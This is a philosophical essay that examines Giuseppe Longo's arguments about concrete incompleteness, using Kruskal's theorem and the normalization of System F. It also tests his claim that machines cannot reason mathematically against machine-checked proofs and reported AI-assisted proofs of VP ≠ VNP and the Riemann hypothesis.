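Some theorems of ordinary mathematical interest about whole numbers cannot be proved in PA, which is called concrete incompleteness. Cheng (2024) argues in *Some Reflections on the Relationship Between Logical Incompleteness and Concrete Incompleteness* that it differs in essential ways from the incompleteness Gödel found. Longo's main example comes from a theorem Joseph Kruskal published in 1960.

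A finite tree starts from a root and branches upwards, and its branches never rejoin. One tree fits into another if we can place its points on points of the other so that the point where two branches split lands on the point where their images split. Branches may get longer. Kruskal's theorem is that in any infinite sequence of finite trees, some tree fits into a later one.

For example, suppose a sequence of trees begins with a root and two branches, shaped like a V. The V fits into any tree that forks, so to avoid a fit, every later tree must be an unbranched stalk. A stalk fits into any other stalk of the same length or longer, so each stalk must be shorter than the one before. Even if the second tree were a stalk with a million points, the sequence would eventually end.

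This theorem cannot be stated directly in PA, because it concerns infinite sequences. Harvey Friedman, an American logician, found a version that can be, by limiting how fast the trees can grow. In his version, for every *k* there is a number *n* such that, in any sequence of *n* trees whose *i*-th tree has at most *k* + *i* points, some tree fits into a later one. This follows from Kruskal's theorem. If sequences without a fit could be arbitrarily long for some *k*, one could piece together an infinite one, because there are only finitely many choices for each tree. Friedman showed that PA cannot prove his version for all *k* at once. For any particular *k*, PA can prove that a suitable *n* exists, because checking a given *n* is a finite calculation.

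Longo is interested in how mathematicians know the theorem is true. They usually learn a proof by contradiction that Crispin Nash-Williams published in 1963. An infinite sequence of trees is bad if no tree in it fits into a later one.

1. Suppose that a bad sequence exists. Among all the trees that begin a bad sequence, choose one with the fewest points, T₀.
2. Among all the bad sequences that begin with T₀, choose the smallest possible second tree, T₁, and continue in this way forever. The sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, … is also bad, because any fit between two of its trees would already have appeared in one of the bad sequences that guided the choice.
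3. Cut the root off each tree, which leaves a list of smaller trees. No bad sequence consists of these pieces. If one did, let T*ₙ* be the earliest tree that supplies a piece to it, and drop everything before that piece. Putting T₀, …, T*ₙ*₋₁ in front of what remains gives a bad sequence whose next tree is smaller than T*ₙ*, although T*ₙ* was as small as possible.
4. By a theorem of Graham Higman, it follows that in any infinite sequence of lists of these pieces, some list fits, piece by piece, into a later list. Apply this to the lists left by T₀, T₁, T₂, … and put the roots back. One of the trees then fits into a later one, so the sequence was not bad after all.

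The step that chooses the smallest trees cannot be carried out in PA. Each time, one takes the least element of a set of numbers, the sizes of the trees with which some bad sequence could continue. If one codes trees as numbers, an infinite sequence of trees becomes a set of numbers, so "some bad sequence" means "there is a set of numbers such that…". PA is a first-order system and cannot express this. Logicians call a set defined in this way Σ¹₁.

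Longo reports that his graduate students readily accept this step. Once they assume that the set has an element, they see that it has a least one, and they don't care how complicated the set's definition is. He adds that the proof ends by showing that no bad sequence exists, so nobody uses the minimal one. The choice must still be justified, because each step in a proof by contradiction has to be legitimate under the assumption.

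### Programs that always stop

Longo's other main case, which he discusses alongside Kruskal's theorem in *Reflections on Concrete Incompleteness* (2011), comes from computer science. In the early 1970s the French logician Jean-Yves Girard invented System F, a small programming language based on the lambda-calculus. Every program in it has a type, a label for the kind of data it handles, and programs can take types as inputs. For instance, the identity program takes any type X, including its own, and returns the function that leaves every item of type X unchanged. Logicians call such definitions impredicative because they define something by reference to a collection that includes it.

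Girard proved that every program in System F nevertheless halts, a result called normalization. Normalization implies the consistency of second-order arithmetic, which extends PA with sets of whole numbers. So by Gödel's second theorem, even second-order arithmetic cannot prove normalization, though for any given program it can prove that the program halts. Girard's proof assigns to each type a set of well-behaved programs. For a type that begins "for every type X", the proof has to define this set by referring to all possible sets of this kind, including the one being defined.

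Longo (1998), in *Prototype Proofs in Type Theory*, defends this circularity with the idea of a prototype proof, following a 1931 remark by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. People prove a statement about all sets by taking an arbitrary set and using only the fact that it is a set. They don't go through all sets one at a time, which would be circular. Longo and two colleagues had turned this idea into a theorem for System F in 1993. In a slight extension of the language, if two programs of the same "for every type" kind give equal results on a single input type, they give equal results on every type. So programs can't inspect the types they receive, and one type can stand for all.

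This theorem gives "generic" an exact meaning and makes the circularity look much less dangerous, but it can't explain why normalization is true. Longo notes that proving the theorem takes only elementary arithmetic, given an easy fact about the order in which programs run. Proving normalization takes more than all of second-order arithmetic, so its strength must come from elsewhere, most obviously from the sets that Girard's proof assumes.

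### Where does the demand for consistency end?

Stronger formal systems do prove these theorems, and computers have checked such proofs. Longo has never denied this. Replying to Friedman on a mailing list for logicians, Longo (2003, *Godel's Theorems*) said that one can prove Friedman's version by induction over a Σ¹₁ set or a very large ordinal. Ordinals continue the whole numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2, … comes ω, then ω + 1, and so on. They are well-ordered, so one can do induction along them. Gerhard Gentzen proved PA's consistency in 1936 by induction up to an ordinal called ε₀. In 1993 Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann gave a proof of Kruskal's theorem that many intuitionists could accept, but they needed induction beyond a much larger ordinal, Γ₀.

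Longo replies that these proofs only postpone the question of why anyone should believe their assumptions. By Gödel's second theorem, only a bigger system can prove that the system they use is consistent, and the bigger system's consistency then needs justifying too. For example, normalization for System F has a proof in third-order arithmetic, which adds sets of sets. Longo says that the consistency of third-order arithmetic is guaranteed by fourth-order arithmetic, and so on. He thinks the regress stops at the geometric judgement, which convinces people without the support of a further system. He grants that the work on ordinals is very informative, but he doesn't find an induction beyond Γ₀ any more evident than the geometric judgement about the number line.

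Longo is right that nobody can base all of mathematics on consistency proofs, but this doesn't make his own stopping point better than others. A set theorist who accepts the axioms of set theory because they seem true of sets has also stopped the regress, and so has someone who simply trusts PA. Finding something evident also doesn't guarantee that it is consistent. Pistone (2018), in *Polymorphism and the Obstinate Circularity of Second Order Logic*, compares Girard's normalization proof with two consistency arguments that failed. Frege gave one for a logic that Bertrand Russell then showed to be contradictory. Per Martin-Löf gave the other for a theory with a type of all types, in which Girard found a contradiction. Both men understood their systems as well as anyone and thought they had good reasons to trust them.

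Longo could reply that well-ordering is far more secure than a type of all types, and it surely is. It is harder for him to show that well-ordering makes these proofs work.

### Which sets are there?

Longo says that well-ordering is "much stronger" than formal induction, but this isn't true when both are applied to the same collection of sets. PA already proves that every non-empty set definable by one of its formulas has a least element. Suppose a definable set has no least element. Then 0 isn't in it, since 0 would be the least. If none of the numbers up to *n* is in it, then *n* + 1 isn't either, since *n* + 1 would be the least. By induction, the set is empty. So the judgement that the numbers are well-ordered goes beyond PA only when it covers sets that PA's formulas cannot define.

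Logicians can add the sets by using a system called ACA₀, which has variables for sets as well as numbers. Under its axioms, a set exists for every condition that one can state by quantifying over numbers alone, and every non-empty set has a least element. ACA₀ proves exactly the same statements about numbers as PA does, even though these axioms resemble Longo's principle. Freund (2021) shows in *Unprovability in Mathematics* how little adding the sets helps, since ACA₀ cannot prove Kruskal's theorem even for binary trees, where each point has at most two branches.

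Longo could object that ACA₀ restricts the judgement too much, because in the tree proof he applies it to a Σ¹₁ condition. One can grant him this too by moving to the system ACA, which has the same set-existence axioms as ACA₀ but guarantees that any condition in its language met by some number is met by a least one, even if the condition quantifies over sets. This gives new theorems of arithmetic, including the consistency of PA. But ACA still can't prove Kruskal's theorem or Friedman's version of it. Nash-Williams's argument requires a system such as Π¹₁-CA₀, whose axioms also provide a set for every condition of the form "for all sets, …".

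| System | Sets it says exist | What it guarantees a least element for | Kruskal's theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACA₀ | Those defined by quantifying over numbers | Every non-empty set | Not provable |
| ACA | The same | Every condition it can express that some number meets | Not provable |
| Π¹₁-CA₀ | Also those defined by "for all sets, …" | Every non-empty set | Provable |

ACA fails because the proof needs the whole infinite sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, … as a finished object, so that one can cut up all its trees and ask about sequences of the pieces. Seeing a smallest tree at each stage isn't enough to collect those trees into a set.

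Results in reverse mathematics, the study of which axioms a theorem needs, confirm this. Freund, Rathjen and Weiermann (2020), in *Minimal bad sequences are necessary for a uniform Kruskal theorem*, report that the general principle that minimal bad sequences exist is equivalent to Π¹₁-comprehension, the set-existence axiom of Π¹₁-CA₀, and is much stronger than Kruskal's theorem. So the step Longo singles out is where one particular proof goes beyond PA, and that proof uses far stronger axioms than the theorem requires. Freund notes that axioms slightly stronger than PA are enough for binary trees.

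A more general theorem, however, does need the whole step. Building a tree from a root and smaller trees is one way to build objects out of smaller ones, and the "uniform" Kruskal theorem covers a large class of such constructions. Freund and colleagues proved, using an extra combinatorial principle, that this theorem is equivalent to Π¹₁-comprehension, and *The uniform Kruskal theorem over RCA₀* (2025) removed the need for that principle. This supports Longo's view a little, since it means that Nash-Williams's idea is unavoidable somewhere, but Π¹₁-comprehension is again an axiom about which sets exist.

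Longo's best answer is that he states the judgement for "a generic non-empty subset", which he explains as one with no specific properties except having an element. He can say that if the judgement holds for any set, the set's definition makes no difference. That is correct, but only once there is a set. Consider the whole numbers that no English phrase of under twenty words describes. There are only finitely many phrases that short, so there must be such numbers, and according to the picture of the number line, one of them is the least. But "the least whole number that no English phrase of under twenty words describes" describes it in thirteen words. The usual way out is to deny that the condition defines a set, because "describes" is too vague or too circular. Nobody could discover this by looking at the number line, where there still clearly seems to be a least such number.

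The Σ¹₁ condition in the tree proof is precise, and hardly any mathematician expects it to cause trouble. But this confidence depends on the idea that there is a definite totality of all sets of whole numbers, over which "for all sets" ranges. A person could be sure that every set has a first element and still doubt that there is such a totality, as Weyl did in *Das Kontinuum* (1918), which rebuilt much of analysis without impredicative definitions. Perhaps Longo could find a bodily origin for the idea of an arbitrary set too, say in picking objects out of a row without following any rule. But he would still need to show how people get from that idea to a totality of all such sets, and looking for the first element on a line doesn't explain that step.

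## Does this show that machines cannot reason mathematically?

Longo also uses the proof of Kruskal's theorem to argue that computers have a limit. At a step like the choice of the smallest trees, Longo wrote in 2005, "computers get stuck", while people carry on because they know what the signs stand for. He never sets the argument out in full, but his papers of that year supply these steps:

1. All that a digital computer does with strings of signs is sequence-matching.
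2. The strings mean nothing to the computer, because meaning arises only when a signal changes what a living thing is already doing.
3. Some proofs have a step that depends on meaning. In the tree proof, one must take some signs to stand for sets and others for their elements, and see that a set of numbers has a least element.
4. A computer therefore cannot take that step, so it cannot reason mathematically as people do.

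The last line could mean that no single formal system proves every truth about whole numbers, which Gödel established in 1931. It could mean that no computer can find, or even check, a proof like that of Kruskal's theorem, but that claim is false. Or it could mean that a computer might find and check such proofs without understanding them, which is still an open question.

### Gödelitis

Gödel's theorem doesn't establish a difference between people and machines. A computer can work with new axioms, just as mathematicians do, so it isn't limited to one formal system. The theorem also applies only to consistent systems, while people make mistakes and machines may too. Turing said in 1947 that such theorems set no limit on how intelligent a machine could be if it doesn't claim to be infallible.

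The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people can see that Gödel's unprovable statement is true, and that the mind therefore can't be a machine. Longo rejects the idea that Gödel's theorem reveals a special human access to truth. He calls the misuse of the theorem "gödelitis" and, in *Mathematical intelligence, infinity and machines*, counts both formalist reductionism and naive Platonism among its symptoms. His 1994 lecture *The difference between Clocks and Turing Machines* (Longo 1995) compared mathematical truths to unicorns. We can define a unicorn even if none exist, and we can define what it means for a statement about numbers to be true, but we have access to particular truths only by proving them.

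The usual reply to Lucas and Penrose is that people know Gödel's statement is true only if they know that the system is consistent. Peano arithmetic (PA) itself proves that if PA is consistent, then Gödel's statement holds. So a computer that is allowed to assume PA's consistency can derive the statement too.

Longo's own argument is open to the same reply. He uses theorems that mathematicians care about instead of Gödel's statement, and a picture of the number line instead of a glimpse of truth. But he still infers a limit on machines from people's ability to see what PA cannot prove. If people state the assumption they are relying on, a computer can use it too.

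### Kruskal's theorem on a computer

Computers have checked both of Longo's main examples using programs called proof assistants. Someone writes out a proof in complete detail, and the proof assistant tests every step against fixed rules.

In 2013 the computer scientist Christian Sternagel published a proof of Kruskal's theorem checked in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which uses higher-order logic. This logic has variables for numbers, sets of numbers, sets of those sets, and so on. Sternagel followed Nash-Williams's argument, including the minimal bad sequence. Dominique Larchey-Wendling has since checked a different proof in the assistant Coq, without assuming "A or not A". Thorsten Altenkirch had already checked the normalization of System F in 1993, in a program called LEGO. He used the Calculus of Constructions with inductive types, whose rules allow impredicative definitions like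 those in Girard's proof.

Isabelle gets past the supposedly impossible step with the general theorem that if some number meets a condition, there is a least number that meets it. "Condition" is a placeholder for any formula in the language, including one that begins "there is an infinite sequence of trees such that…". The program matches the placeholder with the formula and writes down the result. This is sequence-matching, and the program never computes the least number, which Longo says people don't have to compute either.

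So the argument fails between its third and fourth steps. If PA cannot prove a theorem, then PA's rules are not enough, but a computer can follow other rules. Longo describes the tree proof as not formalizable in a "finitistic, mechanisable fashion", as if the two adjectives meant the same thing. But a formula about an infinite set is still a finite string, which a machine can handle without going through every member of the set. Longo also suggests that his geometric judgement might make it undecidable what counts as a proof, which he says would be a problem for machines but not for humans. In higher-order logic, however, a program can always tell whether a fully written-out text is a proof. No program can always tell whether a statement has a proof, but this is already true for PA.

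Longo knew that computers could do a good deal in mathematics. In 1994 he listed the proof of the four colour theorem among the tools mathematicians accept, though he called it a mechanical "folly". A computer had gone through well over a thousand cases for that proof. In 2005 he counted interactive theorem provers among the successes of artificial intelligence. He also said that the parts of mathematics with complete, mechanizable axioms, which he called the most boring parts, were moving to computers. In a footnote from the same year, he mentioned computer-aided proof of normalization before returning to the regress of consistency proofs.

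The footnote suggests a more charitable reading of "computers get stuck". Longo may mean that a computer cannot explain why anyone should trust the axioms it uses. The question of why to trust them is fair, but it's about justification, and people who use the same axioms face it too.

### Who chooses what to prove?

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, and here Longo's doubts were once better founded. In 1994 he called the choice of an induction load a major difficulty for automatic provers, since there are infinitely many candidates. In 2010 he wrote that, except in a few trivial cases, a person has to make this choice. This was somewhat overstated even then, because Robert Boyer and J Moore had been building provers that tried out stronger induction claims by themselves since the 1970s. But nobody had a prover that could do this for important theorems.

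That changed in November 2026, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s and concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In larger tables, the minus signs allow shortcuts that make the determinant easy to compute. VP ≠ VNP means that no comparable shortcuts exist for the permanent, so the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Both proofs have versions in Lean, another proof assistant.

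On 20 November of the same month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis "working with Claude", the company's language model (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a standard estimate. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several Lean checkers had accepted every step.

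Longo's claim about induction no longer holds. Lean builds the whole numbers from 0 and "next number", so even simple facts about addition rest on induction. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need over a year and a half to read the Riemann proof, so no person could have chosen all of its induction claims.

People still did important work. Alpöge chose the problem and steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. People also have to check that the statement proved in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean has no access to what Riemann meant. Meaning therefore has a role in a machine-checked proof, but this role concerns one statement and its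 definitions, not the millions of steps that follow.

Nobody has shown that either theorem needs more than PA, so these results don't test whether a machine can discover a proof that goes beyond it. There is little reason to expect such proofs to be especially difficult for machines, because Lean's rules already include principles much stronger than PA, and an AI system applies them the same way it applies the others.

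### Does an important proof need a new concept?

In 2005 Longo wrote that no important proof comes without a new concept or structure. He went further in *La créativité du vivant face à l'émergence des corrélations*, a chapter on language models published in December 2025, which says that any new proof in mathematics needs new concepts. Taken literally, this is false, since students find proofs all the time using only what is in the textbook. His 2005 claim about important proofs is more interesting, and the Riemann hypothesis is a good test of it.

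The result of this test is still unclear. Alpöge did not release an ordinary paper. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". A library of 17 million lines almost certainly defines many things that nobody had defined before. But for Longo a concept is something that people stabilise through language and shared use, and hardly anyone has used these definitions. By that standard the proof may contain no new concepts yet, although it is undoubtedly important.

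Longo could say that the proof contains new concepts that mathematicians have yet to identify. That may well be right, and the two ideas Alpöge brought together would be the place to start looking. But in that case, a machine helped to produce new concepts before any community had shared them. If the proof contains no new concepts, then an important result was proved without them. The same question applies to VP ≠ VNP, and the answer will depend on what complexity theorists can learn from the proofs.

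### Neural networks and clouds

The AI systems behind these results are neural networks, which Longo never regarded as just another kind of Turing machine. In 2005 he called them a "qualitative change" and an original way to build "extraordinary new machines". Their designers had started from the way the brain's connections change with use, instead of from laws of logic. But he denied that they amounted to a theory of the brain, because living neurons do much else, such as exchanging proteins whose shapes matter. If we say that only the changing connections count, whatever they are made of, we return to the idea that thought is a program that could run on any machine.

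Longo is right about the brain, but a machine doesn't have to work like a brain to prove a theorem. His view of neural networks also weakens the first step of his argument. Neural networks run on ordinary digital computers, and Longo noted in 1994 that researchers were simulating them numerically. So every chip that runs Claude still does only what he calls sequence-matching. If neural networks are still a real departure, then we can infer little about what the whole system can do from what a computer does at the lowest level.

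In a later lecture on his book *Matematica e Senso. Per non divenir macchine*, Longo calls deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, a real and great turning point, but argues that no such method can be general. He cites a 2019 theorem by Shai Ben-David and colleagues and concludes that every new field needs a mathematician to devise a new technique. He says this is why AlphaGo could play Go and very little else. The theorem doesn't support this conclusion, because it shows only that the usual axioms of set theory can't settle whether an idealized learning problem is solvable. It doesn't limit how many practical problems one method can handle. By 2017, AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero had already learned Go, chess and shogi by a single method, and Claude is a general-purpose model.

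Longo compares the output of these systems to clouds. A cloud can take a shape nobody has seen before, and we may recognise an aunt's profile in it, but the cloud has invented nothing. The 2025 chapter applies this to language models. They pick likely continuations of a text, with some randomness added, so they tend towards an average of what people have written. Real invention, he says, goes against average thinking and carries risk, as when a jazz singer varies a standard in front of an audience. He cites his 2023 book *Le cauchemar de Prométhée* to argue that nobody could have deduced the Sun-centred view of the planets from data.

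The comparison works for a poem that seems profound only because a reader makes it so, but not for a proof in Lean, which is correct whoever looks at it. A system working in Lean also isn't limited to the average of existing texts, because the checker rejects failed attempts and the system can keep trying until it finds a proof that nobody has written.

Drawing on a 2023 paper by Reinhard Oldenburg, Longo also predicts in the chapter that language models cannot produce proofs by contradiction, because these need chains of connections too long for current methods, and perhaps for any possible ones. This was already doubtful when the chapter came out. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where such arguments are routine. VP ≠ VNP makes the claim even harder to defend, because Lean defines "A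 ≠ B" to mean that A = B leads to a contradiction, so proving an inequality in that form means deriving a contradiction.

### A proof that nobody has read

One of Longo's other replies is already in the chapter, where he says that if a model's output makes sense, this is because people wrote the sentences it learned from. Claude certainly owes its mathematics to people, which fits Longo's view that mathematical concepts have a long human history. But mathematicians also learn from other people's writing, and their proofs are still their own.

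Longo could also point out that people chose the axioms and asked the questions. This matters to him because he describes proving a theorem as answering a question about a structure, not deriving a formula someone has supplied. It shows that these systems haven't taken over all of mathematics. But most mathematicians never choose an axiom either, and many prove conjectures that someone else made.

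His best reply is that a correct proof is not the same as understanding. Mathematicians who don't object to AI proofs make a similar point. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work, whose real product is human understanding. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee now requires a video in which an author explains the work.

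The committee is talking about human authors, however. A person can submit a proof without understanding it, but that doesn't show whether the system that wrote it understood it. Similarly, the 250,000 pages show that people don't yet know why the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they don't show what Claude understood while working on it.

This reply also has a problem. Either the systems that found these proofs have some understanding, or finding a hard new proof doesn't take understanding, in which case meaning is not needed to find proofs, contrary to the third step of Longo's argument. He would surely accept the second option and say that we need meaning to turn a proof into knowledge. That is a reasonable position, but it no longer implies that there is anything machines will fail to prove.

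In 1950, Turing suggested judging a machine by whether its written answers could pass for a person's. Longo once proposed boredom as the true Turing test. A machine can repeat an operation every nanosecond without tiring, but people get bored after a few rounds, say "OK, I got it" and look towards the horizon. Boredom pushes people to find a pattern that makes further repetition unnecessary, as Gauss did with his sum.

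A machine can find such patterns without feeling bored. A language model asked for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can use Gauss's formula instead of adding them one at a time. Still, the Riemann proof looks like the work of something that never gets bored. A human author would probably have stopped long before page 250,000 to look for an idea that would greatly shorten the proof.

In his 1994 lecture, Longo calculated that imitating a Cray supercomputer with clockwork, at a millimetre per switch, would take more than the surface of the solar system. He concluded that a reduction possible only "in principle" is not worth much. The same could be said of a proof that people can read only in principle. But a proof's length alone is poor evidence that its author lacked understanding. The human proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, fills more than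 ten thousand pages, and the people who wrote it understood a great deal. Mathematicians have spent decades shortening it. If Claude or a later system could shorten the Riemann proof to something people can learn from, it would do what Longo thought only a bored animal would do.
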